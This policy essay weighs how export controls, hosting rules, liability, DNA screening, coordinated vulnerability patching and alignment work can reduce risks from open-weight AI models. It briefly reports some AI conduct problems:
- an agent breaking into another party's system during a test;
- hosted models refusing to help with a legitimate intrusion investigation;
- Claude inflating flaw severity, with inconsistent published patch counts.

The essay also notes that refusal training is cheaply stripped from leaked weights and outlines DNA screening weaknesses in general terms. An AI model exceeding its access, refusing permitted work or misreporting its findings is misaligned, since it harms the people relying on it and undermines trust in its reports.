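*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Published weights are a poor chokepoint. American export rules mostly exclude freely published software, and Stout points out that putting a developer on the Entity List restricts what Americans may send it but not what they may download from it. The law behind most American sanctions also exempts informational materials, an exemption courts relied on when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

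Access to a hosted model is easier to control, as the US government's June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed, but the legal basis is less certain. According to Tech Policy Press in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, export rules traditionally assume that an item moves from one country to another, but a hosted model's weights stay on American servers and only access to them crosses the border. The order was also hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026). Controls on hosted access can make the next model harder to distil.

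Chips and the machines that make them are physical goods, so officials can trace and withhold them. Just Security accepts that controls on chipmaking equipment still impose real costs and delays, but not that they can determine who leads in AI. A delay of some months can be useful to a regulator worried about open weights, even if China eventually catches up, provided somebody uses the time to improve defences.

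### Download sites and government buyers

Hosting sites such as Hugging Face decide which models to carry, what to tell users about a model's origin and which uploaded files to check. A regulator could require them to remove versions altered to help with attacks. The LLaMA leak shows the limits of removal, since Meta got copies deleted within days but the torrent stayed up. Removal might work better for the largest models, such as Kimi K3, because fewer people can store and share files that large.

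Governments can also refuse to buy products that contain particular models. Stout expects restrictions on transactions and services to survive in court more often than bans on files, and cites US measures against the Russian security company Kaspersky as a precedent. A procurement ban protects public bodies from a model that leaks data or behaves badly, and gives developers who want government customers a reason to pass safety tests.

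A procurement ban does not protect public bodies from attackers who use the banned model, and a broad ban could weaken their defences. Hugging Face investigated its July intrusion with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, after hosted models refused to help. A ministry that had banned all Chinese models would have needed an alternative. Procurement rules could avoid this problem by allowing security staff to run banned models on isolated machines.

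### Offences and liability for users and businesses

Laws against hacking, fraud and building biological weapons apply whichever model the offender used. But prosecutors have to identify and arrest the offender, and the United States has charged but never caught the North Korean programmer it blames for WannaCry. Criminal law probably deters domestic fraudsters better than it deters foreign states or terrorists who expect to die.

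Businesses are easier to find. Buytaert argues that each party should answer for the decisions it controls. A company that builds an AI agent on an open-weight model decides which data and tools the agent can use and when it needs a person's approval. If the agent proposes deleting an article from a website, the site's software determines whether the agent has permission, whether anyone can undo the deletion and whether a record remains. Buytaert compares this to road safety, where governments set standards for carmakers, license drivers and, in many states, hold bars liable for serving visibly drunk customers who then cause harm.

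Liability influences a company's decisions only if victims can win their claims. Suppose a customer faces a 5 per cent chance of losing 60, and the company can reduce that chance to 1 per cent by requiring human approval, which costs it 1. Requiring approval prevents an expected loss of 2.4, so it is worth doing. But a company that cares only about its own costs will do it only if at least 42 per cent of such losses lead to a successful claim for the full amount. A legal duty to keep records of what an agent did would make claims easier to prove, and so make liability more effective.

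These controls help with accidents and carelessness by legitimate businesses, but they do little to stop someone who downloads a model to cause harm. Buytaert accepts that blocking a release may be justified where product safeguards and rules on use could not prevent a serious danger in time.

### How providers screen DNA orders

An AI model can explain how to make a pathogen, but the user still needs biological material. According to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, by the think tank IFP, almost every route to engineering a pandemic-capable pathogen relies on synthetic DNA or RNA, and a small number of companies and countries dominate the supply of complex genes. Screening orders to these suppliers works the same way whether the customer used a hosted model, a stolen one or none.

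*CRC-Screen* (2026) describes the usual procedure. An order arrives as a genetic sequence with information about the customer. The provider's software compares the sequence with lists of sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a close match, a person reviews the order, and the provider sometimes asks the customer for further assurances.

Screening in the United States developed in reaction to a series of events, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). Researchers synthesised poliovirus in 2002, and by the mid-2000s private groups had written screening software that gene companies could use voluntarily. IFP finds that two decades of voluntary measures have not produced enough screening or good enough screening. In June 2026, life scientists, security experts and former White House officials were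 still calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping in an open letter covered by the trade publication GEN (2026).

IFP estimates that about 80 per cent of commercial providers would have to screen orders to reduce the risk meaningfully. On this view, full coverage is unnecessary as long as would-be attackers cannot tell which providers screen, because they then risk exposure with any of them. That uncertainty is hard to preserve for years, which is a good argument for legally requiring every provider to screen.

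### Test results for DNA screening

Screening tools do well on standard tests. The US standards agency NIST built a set of sequences based on current recommendations and sent it to tool developers without the answers. Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues report that every tool flagged more than 95 per cent of the sequences it should have flagged (its sensitivity) and classified more than 97 per cent of all the sequences correctly. Most disagreements involved a single tool and came from differences in method or in what counted as a sequence of concern.

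A good screening tool is useful only if providers run it properly, so NIST began monthly tests of the providers themselves in August 2025. Each test has 1,000 sequences, of which 200 are dangerous, 200 are harmless and 600 do not count towards the score. A provider that caught 190 of the 200 dangerous sequences would score 95 per cent, but its true rate could plausibly be between about 91 and 98 per cent. Repeating the test every month narrows that range and can reveal a provider whose screening has deteriorated.

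Even a tool with high scores can produce too many false alarms if dangerous orders are rare. Suppose one order in 100,000 is dangerous and a tool wrongly flags 3 per cent of the harmless ones. Reviewers would see about 3,000 false alarms for each dangerous order. Providers pay for that review, and a company that skips it can deliver faster and more cheaply than its competitors. If review were mandatory, careful companies would no longer be at this disadvantage.

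These scores measure how well companies recognise sequences, but don't show whether their screening would withstand a determined adversary. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reviews the known weaknesses in general terms. A customer may divide an order among providers that do not compare records, AI design tools may produce variants that the software does not recognise, and laboratories with benchtop machines can make DNA themselves, which may bypass a provider's checks. The review cites Wittmann and colleagues' evaluation of four screening systems. Some recently updated tools could detect proteins of concern, but the researchers warned that better AI design would require more robust tools.

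Providers can at least install those updates. A DNA company that improves its screening protects against every model, including ones released years earlier. Providers and makers of benchtop machines already screen for viruses, dangerous bacteria and protein toxins. *Building Barricades* (2026) recommends adding key enzymes that organisms use to make other kinds of toxin, and reports that an industry-led group has begun adding them.

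How well DNA synthesis companies check their customers remains largely unmeasured. *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a plan by the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) to have a team place test orders through companies' ordinary channels, using invented customers as well as sequences. Even excellent results would cover only attacks that need synthetic DNA, and nobody can count the attackers screening has deterred.

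### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Anthropic needed custody of the model to do this, but the flaws that defenders repair stay repaired whatever model an attacker later uses.

The defenders found flaws quickly. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Epoch AI counted public reports of serious flaws from 21 major software organisations and found that June's total was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Some of that rise may have come from more people looking for flaws.

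Repair has been much slower, especially in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of 97 patches, according to its dashboard as quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). The patched share doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Maintainers fixed about 3.2 flaws a day over that period. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

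The backlog is smaller than it looks. Anthropic can miss patches that maintainers release without an announcement, and it sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some may be false alarms. Claude also rates flaws as more serious than maintainers do. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared their ratings of the same findings. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, compared with 51.3 per cent for the maintainers. Garrity also found that the project's published figures were inconsistent. Around the end of August, the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, while Anthropic's detailed ledger listed 202.

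The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the details, because publishing an unpatched flaw shows attackers where to look. It now publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding, so outsiders can later check that the details match what it recorded.

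How quickly flaws get fixed depends mainly on how fast people can review and patch them. By November, outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of nearly 38,000 candidate flaws. Anthropic says some overloaded maintainers asked it to send fewer reports. Companies that repair their own code move faster. Customers of a separate Anthropic product, which uses a weaker model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks.

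Defenders' head start was too short for most open-source projects. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 less than five months after Glasswing began. At about that time, most of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported were still unpatched by either of the counts Garrity compared. Another month of restriction would have allowed about 100 more patches at the observed pace, while doubling the pace for five months would have added nearly 500. This agrees with Commey's finding that faster deployment can help more than a longer window.

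A published patch also protects only the machines it is installed on, as WannaCry showed. According to Anthropic's summary of a June 2026 study, a large fraction of real-world harm comes from flaws that are already public but that only some owners have patched. If AI speeds up the release of patches but owners install them no faster, attackers will have more recent fixes to study and plenty of unpatched machines to attack.

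### Gold Eagle

On 14 July 2026, the White House launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse its June executive order had called for. Its tasks include preventing duplicate searches for software flaws and deciding which repairs to make first, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* (2026). The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that it is based in the Treasury Department and supported by the Pentagon and the homeland security agencies.

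Coordination could solve some of the problems in Glasswing. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and a shared list would keep researchers and maintainers from duplicating work in this way. A clearinghouse could also tell a hospital which ten of a thousand new patches to install first.

Gold Eagle cannot order companies to fix flaws. Its role is mainly to coordinate, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), which also found that the administration had not explained how it would protect the sensitive data it collected. A central list of unpatched flaws would be an excellent target for spies. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts called the government's promises overblown but said the programme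 might help organisations decide what to patch first.

There is little public evidence of Gold Eagle's results. The White House (2026) said in its launch statement that Gold Eagle had begun to receive and prioritise flaws, but did not give the number of patches. It would help to know how long owners take to install a patch after Gold Eagle recommends it, and whether that is faster than for similar flaws outside the programme.

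Gold Eagle may also become a way to control access to new models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a republished CNBC report, cites an anonymous source who said Gold Eagle would let the White House decide which companies get new models. A White House official replied that companies alone decide the timing and scope of their releases. Such control over access would depend on custody of the models, but the work on patches would be useful regardless.

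### Adapting to AI or restricting it

Researchers disagree about whether governments should devote more of their limited money and attention to restricting dangerous capabilities or to preparing for those capabilities to spread.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) argues that restricting a capability becomes less feasible as more developers can build it, and that restriction blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones. The paper defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. This includes avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and repairing the damage. The argument depends on more developers becoming able to build a given capability, a trend that has continued since the paper was written. Once several developers in different countries can build something, restricting it requires persuading or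 compelling all of them, whereas a country can improve its own hospitals' security without anyone else's agreement.

Adaptation can also be too slow. Restriction gets harder with time, but that does not make defence easy, as the backlog of open-source flaws shows. Bernardi and co-authors present adaptation as a complement to restriction, so this objection applies mainly to people who cite them as a reason to give up on restriction altogether.

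In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*, Toner (2025) suggests treating the time before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer". When a leading model first shows a dangerous ability, governments learn that others will probably have it soon, and can use the interval to prepare. They can act on this concrete warning instead of having to predict years ahead which dangers AI will create.

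Measured lags of a few months suggest the buffer is short. A few months is enough time to update screening software or patch a browser, but not to pass a screening law or replace a hospital's old machines. Governments therefore have to finish the slow work before the warning arrives, so Toner's approach faces the same forecasting problem as any other. Restricting access to the model can also lengthen the buffer, so even someone who thinks nonproliferation fails in the long run may want some restrictions.

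In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from many kinds of harm, over nonproliferation. They argue that nonproliferation is hard to enforce, concentrates power in a few companies and leaves society brittle if a restriction fails. They also doubt that safeguards inside a model can do much, because a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to tell whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster. An email filter can check the sender, the link and thousands of similar messages. Evidence from cyber security supports this argument, as the NCSC judged that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen.

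The argument for resilience is less convincing for an engineered pandemic. Society can learn from a wave of fraud and do better next time, but that approach assumes people can recover from the first disaster. Vaccines, protective equipment and better ventilation would all help, but many people could die before these measures were ready.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defends nonproliferation for AI capabilities that could let terrorists cause mass casualties. It proposes tracking advanced AI chips somewhat as governments track nuclear material, protecting model weights against theft and building safeguards into models. Simple arithmetic supports limiting the number of people who hold such a capability. If each holder has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, 10,000 independent holders create a 63 per cent chance of at least one that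 year. With 1,000 holders, the chance is about 10 per cent. An imperfect restriction that keeps out nine in ten potential holders would therefore still be very valuable.

The critics' best reply is that model weights are much easier to copy than uranium. A restriction may cut the number of holders to 1,000 for six months, but then someone publishes a model and the number rises to 10,000 or more. Effective chip tracking would also need Chinese cooperation and close surveillance of private companies. Stout adds that restricting open models would protect a few American firms from competition, so some support for the restrictions may be self-interested.

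Much of this disagreement disappears when the question is limited to a specific capability at a specific time. Once a model is public, only adaptation is left. For an unreleased model with a dangerous ability in biology, restriction is worth a good deal, because the harm could be enormous and human vulnerability to disease can't be patched like software. In cyber security, funding to help maintainers fix software and owners install patches looks more productive than a long restriction, although defenders still benefit from a head start. The remaining dispute is about how much freedom and competition to give up for a delay that may last only months, and the lag measurements cannot settle that.

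### Whether fragile rules favour technical safety work

Many technical safeguards depend on custody of the model just as much as pre-deployment rules do. Some people argue that effort is better spent on technical safety research because one leak can make a rule moot, whereas nobody can undo a scientific discovery. They are right about discoveries, but a leak can still defeat safeguards built on them.

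| Technical measure | What it does for a copy outside custody |
|---|---|
| Monitoring, output filters and account bans | Nothing, since they run on the host's servers |
| Refusal training | Works until someone removes it, which is cheap |
| Filtering of training data | Withholds the knowledge until someone with suitable data restores it |
| Alignment training | Keeps working for users who have no reason to remove it |
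| Defensive tools, such as automatic patching | Protects the target whichever model the attacker has |

Alignment research tries to make models pursue the goals that their developers and users intend. It can still help after a developer no longer controls access to a model, because other developers can apply published methods to their own models, and a company that downloads a well-aligned model has no reason to make it less reliable. Alignment reduces accidents, such as an agent breaking into someone else's system during a test. It does not prevent deliberate misuse, because a model that faithfully does what its user wants will also do what a criminal wants.

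The benefit of a technical method also depends on how many developers adopt it. If nine out of ten companies use better-aligned models, roughly nine tenths of them are safer from accidents. But an attacker can choose the one model in ten whose training data nobody filtered, so filtering does little to protect the public from misuse until nearly every developer of the most capable open-weight models uses it. Developers have been slow to voluntarily adopt even hostile fine-tuning tests.

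A law can make developers more likely to adopt controls that work after release, and a rule that requires them to filter training data still has some effect on every copy of a model once they no longer control it. The fragility of pre-deployment rules is therefore a reason to choose rules with lasting effects and to prefer technical work that still functions outside a company's servers. It is a poor reason to move money from governance to technical research in general, because a leak that made a licence ineffective would also make a better output filter ineffective.
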